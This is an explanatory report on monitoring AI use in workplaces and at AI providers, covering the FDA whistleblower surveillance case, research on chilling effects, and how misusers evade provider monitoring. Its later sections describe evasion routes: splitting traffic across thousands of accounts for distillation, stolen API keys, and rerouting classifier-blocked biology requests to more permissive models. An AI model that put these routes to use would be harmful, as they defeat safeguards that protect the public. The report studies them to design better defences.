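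Employers will make such reports less often, but usually with better information. They know the employee's name, workplace and colleagues, and a personnel officer may be able to learn within an hour whether an alarming prompt came from a thriller the employee is writing. If someone appears to be in immediate danger, the employer should call the police first and complete the paperwork afterwards. If the employer suspects theft or espionage, there is normally time for a lawyer to review the evidence and for somebody to ask the employee about it before the employer contacts the authorities.

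## Limiting chilling effects and keeping trust

Most people in a monitored organisation will never cause a serious alert, but monitoring may still change how they behave. They may avoid sensitive questions, keep quiet about problems at work, resent their employer or move to unmonitored tools. Some of these reactions make the monitoring less effective, because an employer depends on reports from colleagues and can't see what staff type into personal AI accounts.

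There is fairly good evidence that workplace monitoring makes people slightly more stressed. The evidence that it leads them to break more rules is weaker, and very little research deals with AI use directly.

### The scientists who complained about medical devices

Starting in 2007, a group of scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that managers were approving devices for detecting breast and colon cancer without enough testing. They took their complaints to Congress, the health department's inspector general and the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. Newspapers later published details from manufacturers' confidential applications. After one of these articles appeared in March 2010, lawyers for GE Healthcare asked the FDA to find the source.

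On 22 April 2010 the FDA began monitoring the computer of Robert Smith, a medical officer quoted in the article. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), one program took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords. Another copied the contents of his hard drive and sometimes of personal memory sticks he had plugged in. The FDA also recovered files he had deleted from a memory stick before using it at work, according to the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014).

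A manager had given the monitoring contractors a one-page list of search terms. It included the word "colonography", the letter K followed by numbers (the code for one kind of device application), and the names of six colleagues. Managers suspected Smith of secretly writing those colleagues' reports, so from the first day the monitoring was meant to find ghostwriting as well as a leaker. By the end of June the FDA was monitoring four of the six colleagues too.

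The software captured whatever was on the screen, regardless of the search terms, and the contractors looked for relevant images afterwards. They therefore obtained emails to congressional staff, messages to personal lawyers and drafts of whistleblower complaints. In an interim report in June, they sorted the people Smith communicated with into categories, one of which included a member of Congress. One contractor later testified that nobody at the FDA had suggested narrowing the monitoring.

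Smith went on administrative leave in July 2010, and his appointment expired at the end of that month. Of the four other scientists, two also lost their jobs, one received notice of removal but later got a temporary reappointment, and one stayed.

In May 2012 a contractor preparing the FDA's monitoring records for printing put about 80,000 pages on a public website, where anyone could search them for six days. The pages included the scientists' confidential messages, as well as the confidential manufacturers' information that the monitoring was meant to protect. Officials submitted the order form only after the contractor had finished the job, and it wrongly stated that the files contained no personal information.

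### What the inquiries concluded

The monitoring never established who had leaked to the newspapers. The screenshots could only record what the scientists did after April 2010, when the leak had already happened. A contractor testified that his firm could have searched old emails on the FDA's servers but, as far as he knew, did not. Another contractor told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it was generally impossible to find evidence of past leaks, because people tend to leak through personal webmail. A search of old work emails might have failed too, but it would have been much less intrusive, and the FDA could have tried it first.

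The monitoring did find other disclosures. In 2011 the FDA wrote to tell several companies that an employee had emailed their confidential information to someone without authorisation.

The two inquiries judged the monitoring differently. *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* was written by staff for two Republicans, Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, and the FDA had captured emails of some of the lawmakers' aides. The report concluded that the monitoring was unlawful where it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. The inspector general left it to the courts to decide whether the monitoring was legal. He found no evidence that the FDA had targeted messages to Congress or that anyone had opened the keystroke logs, but he criticised the agency for starting without legal advice and without considering alternatives to computer monitoring.

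House Democrats defended the FDA at a hearing by citing the inspector general, who had found the surveillance "reasonable", according to the Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014). This overstates his finding. He called the FDA's concern about leaks reasonable, but did not say the same of its response.

In 2015 the Office of Special Counsel found the claims about unsafe devices unsubstantiated (Brennan, 2015, *US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated*). The law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. Without that protection, few people would report anything, because they would have to be certain they were right.

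Neither inquiry measured whether other FDA scientists became less willing to complain. Some probably did, but the case is better evidence of how monitoring can expand than of how much it deters people from speaking up.

An employer that logs every AI prompt could make the same mistake without installing any special software. Staff may use one chatbot to check a spreadsheet, ask about their legal rights and draft a letter to a regulator, and all of it will be in the log when a manager wants to find a leaker.

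### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Two meta-analyses combine the results of many earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

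| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (37 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | Not reported separately | 0.09 (11 samples) |

Monitoring has a small but fairly consistent effect on stress. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored staff had above-median stress, compared with 46% of the others.

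Neither meta-analysis found a reliable effect on overall performance. An early version of Ravid and colleagues' work found a small gain (0.11) on a narrower measure of how well people did their core tasks, but the published version, which had more samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

Some individual studies are more favourable. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found that monitoring in call centres was associated with better performance and had no significant link to rule-breaking. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) found a positive link between monitoring and performance among 223 employees in China, partly because monitored staff felt more confident in their abilities. Monitoring may well help in some jobs, especially those with simple, repeated tasks, but the average across studies is close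 to zero.

Results also vary widely around these averages. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between studies. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less rule-breaking in nearly three settings out of ten. The restaurants where theft fell after monitoring software was introduced could be among them.

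Most of this research is a poor match for AI use. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the fieldwork took place in call centres. In one laboratory study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Experiments this short may miss the strain of being observed every day, which could explain why the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in workplaces but zero in laboratories. Reading someone's conversations with a chatbot is also more personal than counting their calls, so the effect on stress could be larger, though these studies can't be used to estimate by how much.

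### When monitored people break more rules

The positive correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking has at least two possible explanations. Monitoring might provoke people to break rules, or employers might monitor more closely where staff already misbehave. The correlation alone can't show which is right, because nearly all the samples came from workplaces, where few studies were true experiments.

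Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property and deliberately working slowly. To test whether monitoring was the cause, the researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance. All of them had a chance to cheat, and those who expected surveillance cheated more.

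The proposed explanation is that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own behaviour. Participants who expected surveillance were more likely to say that the person in charge of it was responsible for how they behaved. Employees may feel less need to police their own conduct if their employer already does it. Participants cheated less under surveillance if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

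This is plausible, but the experiment has limits. Cheating on a short task differs from stealing from an employer who can dismiss you. Participants reported their own sense of responsibility, and their answers may partly have been excuses for what they had done. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because with about 100 people in each group, even a rise in cheating from 30% to 40% could easily be due to chance. Siegel and colleagues' results aren't fully independent support, because they include data from Thiel's research group.

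Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offence when a specific punishment follows, as when a shop worker knows that a camera covers the till. Their results apply more to general surveillance, where people know they are being watched but not which actions would be punished. An alert for uploading client files is more like the till camera, while a log of every prompt that managers may read for any reason is closer to the surveillance in the experiment.

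Monitoring can also weaken other efforts to encourage honesty. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired online workers for a real task and told some of them about the organisation's values, such as its social responsibility or code of ethics. These workers misbehaved less, but most of the benefit disappeared when they also learned that the employer was monitoring them. Burbano and Chiles suggest that the workers felt less trusted. An employer that introduces AI monitoring alongside a campaign about shared values may therefore get less from the campaign than it expects.

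### Do people avoid lawful topics?

A chilling effect, in the strict sense, requires people to give up something lawful, which makes it different from stress and cheating. The best-known evidence of this effect comes from a 2016 study in which Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, examined 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He chose the subjects from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, because he thought readers might worry about being seen to look them up.

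Penney compared traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents about American internet surveillance. He fitted a trend to the earlier months and checked whether the later months departed from it, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Views fell by roughly 20%, and traffic that had been rising began to decline. Other groups of articles did not show the same pattern.

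The study's main weakness is that it depends on a single date. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Fighting in Gaza in November 2012, for example, drew many readers to the article on Hamas, which made traffic in later months look low by comparison. Traffic counts at the time also left out visits from mobile phones, so some readers who seemed to have stopped reading may only have changed devices. The comparison articles reduce this problem but don't remove it, because readers of different subjects may have moved to phones at different rates.

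Page counts also can't show who stopped reading or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The study is reasonable evidence that some people avoid lawful reading when they learn about surveillance, but the 20% figure shouldn't be used to predict what AI users will do.

The chilling effect could be larger with AI, because a question to a chatbot reveals more than a visit to an encyclopaedia page and the account often has a name attached. It could also be smaller, because a chatbot can feel private when no person seems to be listening, as it apparently did to the woman in Florida whom Anthropic reported to the police. People who don't know about monitoring have no reason to hold back, but they may feel betrayed when they find out.

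There is little direct evidence on whether people withhold questions from AI systems they believe are monitored. This evidence is hard to collect because logs don't include questions people decided not to ask. Researchers can survey people about these questions, but respondents may exaggerate how much they care about privacy or fail to notice their own caution.

Some organisations do give up lawful uses of AI. Willing reports that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted internal use of Anthropic's strongest models while Anthropic required 30-day retention for them. A company's lawyers can read the retention terms and compare products, but an individual with an embarrassing medical question may never read the terms, or may assume the worst.

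A provider could test for chilling effects by changing the wording of its privacy notice for randomly chosen users, then comparing how often each group asks about lawful but sensitive subjects such as abortion, debt or depression. It would need only anonymous totals. If users who saw a prominent warning asked less about depression than other users did, but just as much about cooking, that would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than a survey.

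### When staff move to unapproved tools

An employee who dislikes monitoring can switch to a personal AI account on their phone. This use of unapproved tools, often called shadow AI, leaves the employer with less information than it had before it introduced the monitoring.

Unapproved use is common. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking company policy with it, such as by putting sensitive information into free public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and passed off its output as their own work.

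These figures don't show that monitoring drives people away from approved tools. Staff may use a personal account because it has a better model, because their employer offers no AI tool, or because they want the credit for work that AI did. Staff with that last motive might hide their AI use even if their employer kept no logs.

A small shift to personal accounts can cancel the benefit of more thorough monitoring. Suppose an employer's narrow system finds 70% of the client files that staff upload to the approved chatbot. If 5% of all client-file uploads go to personal accounts, where the system finds none, it finds about 67% overall (0.95 × 0.70). A fuller system, which intrudes on everybody by reading every conversation, might find 80% of uploads to the approved chatbot. But if it drives the share going to personal accounts up to 20%, it finds only 64% overall (0.80 × 0.80).

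The employer can estimate the size of the shift from its network records. If traffic to public AI sites rises and use of the approved tool falls in the weeks after the employer announces monitoring, some staff have probably moved to the public sites. The records won't show staff who use their own phones and mobile connections, so the shift may be larger than it appears. Blocking public AI sites without offering a good alternative is likely to push more people onto their phones.

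The most useful response is probably to make the approved tool as good as the ones staff use at home. An employer can also tell staff which kinds of work they may do in a personal account. Someone who wants help with a difficult email to a colleague about childcare does not endanger client data, and the security team gains nothing from logging the conversation.

### What reduces the harm

Clear notice is the best-supported countermeasure, though its benefits are limited. Ravid and colleagues found that people had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. But people can accept monitoring and still be affected by it, and Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring was stressful whatever form it took.

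Telling staff that they are monitored helps only if the notice is specific. Each time FDA staff logged in, they saw a banner stating that they had no right of privacy on the system and that the agency might record anything. The banner did not mention that the agency might take screenshots every few seconds, and the scientists whose screens were captured got no warning when this began. Such a banner may help an employer in court, but it does not show honest staff which activities are safe. Some will ignore it, and others will assume that someone reads everything.

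The CIPD, Britain's professional body for personnel managers, also recommends consulting staff before monitoring begins and checking that the system does not discriminate against minority groups, according to IFSEC Global. Consultation can improve the system as well as people's opinion of it. For example, a toxicologist can warn the security team that a filter for poisons will flag most of her work.

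Limiting monitoring to a narrow purpose makes sense, but the research on it is mixed. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for safety or administrative reasons was associated with better task performance (0.20), while monitoring with no stated reason was not. Siegel and colleagues also compared stated purposes and found no clear differences. The FDA case provides a stronger argument, because nobody there had to justify extending a leak inquiry to ghostwriting or adding four more people to the list. In 2013 the FDA adopted an interim policy that requires a senior official to approve monitoring in writing, with the reason and the scope. An employer that wants to use its AI logs for a new purpose should have to write down why, get a lawyer's approval and tell staff before it starts.

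AI logs should not affect performance ratings. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was linked to clearly lower job satisfaction when combined with performance targets (−0.25), but the link was small and uncertain without them (−0.08). In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that when supervisors used monitoring to control staff, performance fell and misconduct rose.

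Using the data for feedback instead may avoid these problems if employees find the feedback useful, but Siegel and colleagues found that systems which gave feedback were associated with more stress (0.27) and lower satisfaction (−0.31) than systems that gave none. Many of those systems probably showed call centre staff how far behind they were. Until there is better evidence, security logs are a poor source of coaching material. Managers who need to know whether staff use the AI licences the company pays for can get totals for each department.

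Rating employees on their AI use could also distort the log. If employees think that asking basic questions makes them look incompetent, they will ask them elsewhere. If they think heavy use earns praise, they may send pointless prompts, which makes it harder to spot a stolen account by its unusual volume of use.

Whistleblowers need confidentiality as well as a promise that nobody will punish them. The House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the FDA's interim policy controlled who could approve monitoring but still let officials see protected messages. They recommended procedures to identify these messages and filter them out, so that the agency would neither keep nor share them.

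Whistleblowing complaints are difficult to filter out of AI logs. A filter has to scan a conversation to recognise a complaint, and a thief could add a few lines about fraud to a stolen document to keep reviewers away from it. An employer can send possible whistleblowing material to an outside lawyer, who decides whether the security team may see any of it. It should also offer a reporting channel outside its AI tools and network, and tell staff to use it, because keeping complaints out of the logs is more reliable than any filter.

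Only indirect evidence supports giving employees a right to contest alerts. Fair treatment reduced cheating in an experiment by Thiel and colleagues, but it consisted of respect and prompt payment, not a hearing. The better reason for the right is that it makes findings more accurate, since the employee often knows the innocent explanation. Colleagues may also be more willing to report a concern if they know the person will be able to respond.

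### Giving people reasons to stay loyal

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat centre have argued since 2016 that organisations rely too much on restricting, monitoring and punishing staff. They call these negative incentives, and warn that overusing them can create the resentment that leads some insiders to do harm. They recommend adding three kinds of positive incentive: engaging work, good relationships with colleagues, and support from the organisation, such as fair pay, flexible arrangements and help in a crisis.

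The researchers regarded organisational support as the foundation for the other two. In a small survey of organisations with insider threat programmes, those that gave their staff better support reported less insider misconduct. But well-run organisations may have less misconduct for many reasons, and the researchers described their work as exploratory. Nobody has shown how many thefts a particular benefit or policy prevents.

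Support could plausibly have changed some of the cases insider threat programmes study, such as that of Chelsea Manning, whose distress was obvious to her supervisors. It would probably have done less to stop Edward Snowden, who objected to the surveillance itself. Most positive incentives are still worth having even if they prevent no espionage.

AI providers can give people who make borderline requests a legitimate way to do their work, though they can't offer them fair pay or a kind manager, as an employer can. An honest security researcher whose prompts keep triggering refusals may start disguising them, and so look like an attacker. A quick way to verify such users would give them a reason to be open about their work, and the provider's reviewers would see fewer disguised prompts from honest people.

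### A sample notice for staff who use AI

The notice below suits a medium-sized employer that reviews its own logs. The employer would have to change the details to fit its system and add whatever local law requires.

> We record the prompts, files and answers in the company's AI assistant, and the actions its agents take, to find stolen accounts, leaks of client data and other serious misuse. Software checks these records. If it flags a possible problem, Priya Shah or Tom Reed in the security team may read that part of the conversation, and they must record their reason. Your manager can't open your conversations and will see an extract only if a formal inquiry needs it. We delete ordinary conversations after 30 days. We keep log-in details and alerts for a year, and flagged text until we close the case. The law may require us to keep records longer or hand them over. We do not use these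 records to rate your work or set your pay, and we do not search them for union activity, complaints about the company, or contact with lawyers or regulators. If a reviewer comes across any of these, they must stop reading and ask our outside lawyer what to do. You can report wrongdoing through the independent ethics line, which this system does not monitor, or directly to a regulator. If we open an inquiry about you, we will show you the evidence and hear your side before we decide on any discipline. We may wait to tell you if someone is in danger or evidence could disappear. You can appeal to the head of personnel.

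The notice names the reviewers because "authorized personnel", the phrase in the FDA's banner, could mean almost anyone. It also states the exceptions. A promise that nobody will ever read a conversation would reassure staff more at first, but they would stop believing it after the first inquiry.

Each sentence in the notice has to match how the system works. If managers can open the log, the employer should remove their access before publishing the notice, not just tell them not to open it. The employer should also date each version of the notice and announce changes, so that staff can tell whether the monitoring has expanded since they first agreed to it.

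A provider needs a shorter notice, placed where people will see it. Two sentences beside the chat window would cover the main points: "Software checks chats for signs of serious harm, and trained staff may read the ones it flags. If we think someone's life is in danger, we may contact the police." Some people in distress would probably say less after reading that, so the provider should also show them a confidential helpline.

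## Monitoring people who know they are being monitored

When an organisation explains its monitoring to staff, anyone planning harm learns about it too. Some of those people will give up, but others will change their behaviour to avoid detection. Monitoring that everyone knows about therefore tends to catch only careless offenders.

### The spy who searched for his own name

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. For most of the six years before his arrest, he worked almost unsupervised at the State Department, with a computer connected to the FBI's case system. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he made thousands of searches for sensitive material he did not need for his work. He also searched for his own name, his home address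 and the places where he left packages for his handlers, to check whether anyone was investigating him.

In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's hunt for a Russian mole. He was the mole, but the investigators suspected a CIA officer. Staff had uploaded many of the investigation's documents by mistake, and Hanssen learned the officer's name within a day. The discovery was one of his reasons for returning to espionage that year, after a break of more than seven years.

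The FBI's case system could record searches, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation, so nobody looked at Robert Hanssen's. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating. Instead, the FBI identified him in late 2000 from information it received about the mole.

Hanssen also had excuses ready. After breaking into his colleagues' computers, he reported the break-in himself, saying he had done it to demonstrate poor security, and nobody questioned him. When specialists later found a password-breaking program on his machine, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. An employer can make the first excuse harder to use by requiring written permission before any security test.

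Hanssen told investigators he would never have spied if he "had thought that the risk of detection was very great". A convicted spy is a poor witness to his own motives, but the timing of his breaks from spying gives his claim some support. He stopped in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed and the FBI and CIA began a new mole hunt that he knew about. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspector general doubted that. Fear of detection may have stopped him, but he later resumed spying.

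The inspector general recommended immediate warnings of improper access to sensitive cases, and audits to find employees checking whether they were under investigation. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that four years later, auditors found the FBI had made significant progress on computer security but still had significant weaknesses.

An employer that connects an AI assistant to all its files could give employees the same opportunity Hanssen had to check whether they are under investigation. If an employee asks, the assistant might find the answer in a case file. The assistant should therefore not be able to search inquiry records. Asking the question isn't in itself evidence of guilt, since an employee made anxious by the monitoring notice might ask it too.

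Administrators are harder to monitor than Hanssen was, because they may be able to switch off a log or delete entries from it. Others know which machines record less, as Snowden did. An employer can limit this risk by immediately copying each log entry to a system run by different people. The employer should also set up an alert for when a normally busy log receives unusually few entries.

### Why patient people are hard to find

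Because anomaly detection looks for departures from habit, it is unlikely to catch an employee who steals only the files they use every day, at their usual rate. Hanssen's searches might also have looked normal if software had compared them only with his own past behaviour, because he had been making them for years. A rule that flagged people searching for their own names in an espionage database would have worked better, because few people have an innocent reason to do it repeatedly.

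The mix of offenders also changes when people know they are being monitored. Suppose 100 people misuse an organisation's AI tools, 80 of them carelessly and 20 carefully, and monitoring catches 75% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. Suppose also that when the organisation announces the monitoring, 40 of the careless offenders stop, 20 become careful and 20 carry on as before.

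| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Careless offenders | 80 | 20 |
| Careful offenders | 20 | 40 |
| Caught | 62 | 19 |
| Not caught | 38 | 41 |
| Recall | 62% | 32% |

The announcement has reduced misuse by 40%, but recall has halved, and slightly more offenders now escape. A manager who saw only the number of people caught would think misuse had fallen by more than two thirds. Any estimate of recall made before the announcement would now be far too high.

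### How AI users adapt

Some people who misuse AI divide their work between accounts. OpenAI (2025) banned several accounts that were developing malware and concluded that one Russian-speaking operator managed them. In a larger case, a company in China built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to pose as the people on them, though it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

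Other offenders use someone else's account. A business normally connects its software to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a lone activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. All the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

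A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the attack look like the activity of the customer, who may even have passed an identity check. If the customer's traffic varies a lot from day to day, the provider may not notice a small increase, but the customer knows what its own programs are supposed to do. Providers should therefore show customers how each key is being used and let them cancel it immediately.

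Criminals now steal and sell access to AI as a business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent cloud bills that cost victims hundreds of thousands. Underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which cites Google. Prices may have risen because more criminals want this access, or because providers have made it harder to get.

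People also combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports another case, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same group. Each company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model, and that part may look harmless.

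One of Anthropic's biological cases shows how quickly users can return after a ban. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

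Forcing someone to use a weaker model can still reduce the danger. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest ones. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mostly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

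### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest known operations of this kind try to copy the model itself by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it secretly with Claude, using false accounts and stolen keys. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

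Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusations deserve some caution, but other American companies report similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Google (2026) reports that private companies around the world frequently try to copy its models. One attempt used more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

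Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts shows why alerts on single accounts can miss such campaigns.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | about 771,000 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
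| Moonshot, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an occasional user's, and no sensible limit on volume would stop it. Its requests may also be ordinary programming questions. Moonshot's requests were especially hard to recognise because, according to Anthropic, many came from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Just Security reports that another network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts in such campaigns, others replaced them within hours.

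### Models that no provider can monitor

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The developers can't see how people use them, so they can't flag a conversation or ban a user. Strict monitoring by one provider may therefore push some misuse to open-weight models, where nobody can see it.

OpenAI found signs of this in the case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. The user described a much wider covert influence programme, with hundreds of staff and thousands of false accounts, that relied partly on locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

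But people don't always switch to an unmonitored model, even when they could. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, whose operators used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy. They could have used open-weight models, and OpenAI could not determine why they chose an American company's model. They may have found it better or more convenient, or may not have expected OpenAI to notice.

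Monitoring can reduce harm even when some banned users move to another model. As a rough example, suppose a provider bans 100 equally harmful operations. Forty stop, and 60 move to an open-weight model that makes them 70% as effective. The bans prevent 58% of the harm, with 40 percentage points coming from the operations that stopped and 18 from those that became less effective (60 × 0.3). If the open-weight model were just as good, the bans would prevent only 40%.

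The provider also can no longer monitor the 60 operations that moved. Before banning an account, it should therefore collect the evidence that victims, other companies or the police will need, unless waiting would allow more harm.

Distillation can make this problem worse. Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to a model that another company trains on Claude's answers. If that company then publishes the new model's weights, people can use the copied abilities without any monitoring. If a provider fails to stop this copying, its bans could later become less effective.

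Misuse of open-weight models can still show up elsewhere. Social media companies removed almost 200 accounts in the first days of the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, according to the user's own report, and the posts OpenAI found had almost no audience. Banks can stop payments to scammers, and companies can fix the weaknesses that hackers look for. An employer can also control which models run on its own computers. If an employee runs one at home, the employer's best chance of detecting this is to notice company files leaving its network.

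### Linking accounts and checking identities

If someone uses many accounts, providers can investigate them together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes DeepSeek accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which together can expose a network. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, instead of banning them one at a time.

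Linking accounts can also tie innocent people to someone else's misuse, since students at one university share a network and relatives may share a payment card. If a provider links 5,000 accounts and is wrong about 1% of them, a single decision could ban 50 innocent people. A link alone should therefore justify closer review, but not a ban. Linking also works poorly against stolen keys, because those accounts belong to unrelated customers.

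Identity checks make new accounts harder to create. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the account holder to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. However, Anthropic describes a criminal group that used automation to pass identity checks on financial and shopping sites, and tricked other people into completing them. Anthropic has not published how many offenders its own checks stop.

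These checks are a serious burden for some honest users. People without the right documents may lose access, and a dissident may have good reason not to link a passport to their questions. The provider also has to protect a new store of these documents. It makes sense to ask for identity documents only when a user seeks a dangerous capability or there are specific signs of misuse.

Graded access gives verified users abilities that ordinary accounts don't have. Anthropic argues this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because the same question can serve medicine or weapons. In two of its cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it targets known biological weapons.

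Verifying someone's identity does not show what they intend. One attacker, who had broken into companies and extorted them, claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to those same companies. A graded access programme creates trusted insiders, and the provider therefore has to keep monitoring them after admitting them. The provider should also offer small laboratories and independent researchers a way to qualify, or only people at famous institutions will benefit.

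### Random reviews and decoys

Random review is hard to plan around because nobody knows when it will happen. The FBI might have caught Hanssen this way. If it had reviewed the searches of a random 2% of the system's users each month, it would have had about a 77% chance of reviewing his at least once in six years (1 − 0.98⁷²). The reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem, but his repeated searches for his own name and the places where he left packages would have been easy to question.

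In 1994, after the arrest of another spy, FBI managers asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. The refusal was defensible, because such tests can wrongly implicate many innocent people and people may learn to beat them. But the FBI could still have used random audits of search logs, because a reviewer can see in a log what someone did and doesn't have to guess from their pulse whether they are lying.

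Random review works best for a small group with a lot of access, such as administrators and the people who read AI logs. It is nearly useless for finding one dangerous account among a million, and it will miss anyone whose records look entirely normal. It also exposes people to scrutiny when nobody suspects them of anything, so an employer should start with file access and agents' actions and leave private conversations alone.

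A decoy is a fake file or password that nobody needs for their work. The system raises an alert if someone opens the file or tries the password. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees. One is a thief with a 30% chance of opening a decoy, and one honest employee opens a decoy by accident. About 23% of alerts would then point to the thief (0.3 / 1.3), compared with under 1% for a detector that flags one in a hundred honest employees.

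The numbers in this example are invented, and the case for decoys rests more on this reasoning than on published results from AI monitoring. The way criminals look for keys suggests that decoys could work against them. Anthropic describes one operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for passwords and keys, and used software to verify the findings. A false key hidden in an app could reveal this kind of search as soon as the thief tested the key.

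AI assistants could make decoy files less useful inside a company. An assistant that searches every folder to answer a harmless question may open a decoy without its user knowing the file exists. The log should record whether a person or an assistant opened the file and, if it was an assistant, what the user had asked for. Decoys also fail against someone who knows where they are or who steals only from their own project. A decoy should not be something that many honest employees would open out of curiosity, such as a file labelled as a list of colleagues' salaries.

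### Sharing warnings and limiting every account

Sharing information helps when an operation uses several companies' models. Industry partners who had seen the same behaviour helped Anthropic attribute some of the distillation campaigns. In the dating app case, Anthropic sent its findings to the companies whose models handled images and suggested replies. Researchers outside the industry can also help, as when Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that studies the Wagner mercenary organisation.

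If one provider wrongly marks a security teacher as a criminal and others copy the decision, the teacher could lose access to every major model at once. Companies should therefore share the evidence of an attack, such as the internet addresses it used, and each should make its own decision about an account. They also need a way to withdraw a warning. Sharing won't help against misuse of open-weight models, or of models from providers that don't take part.

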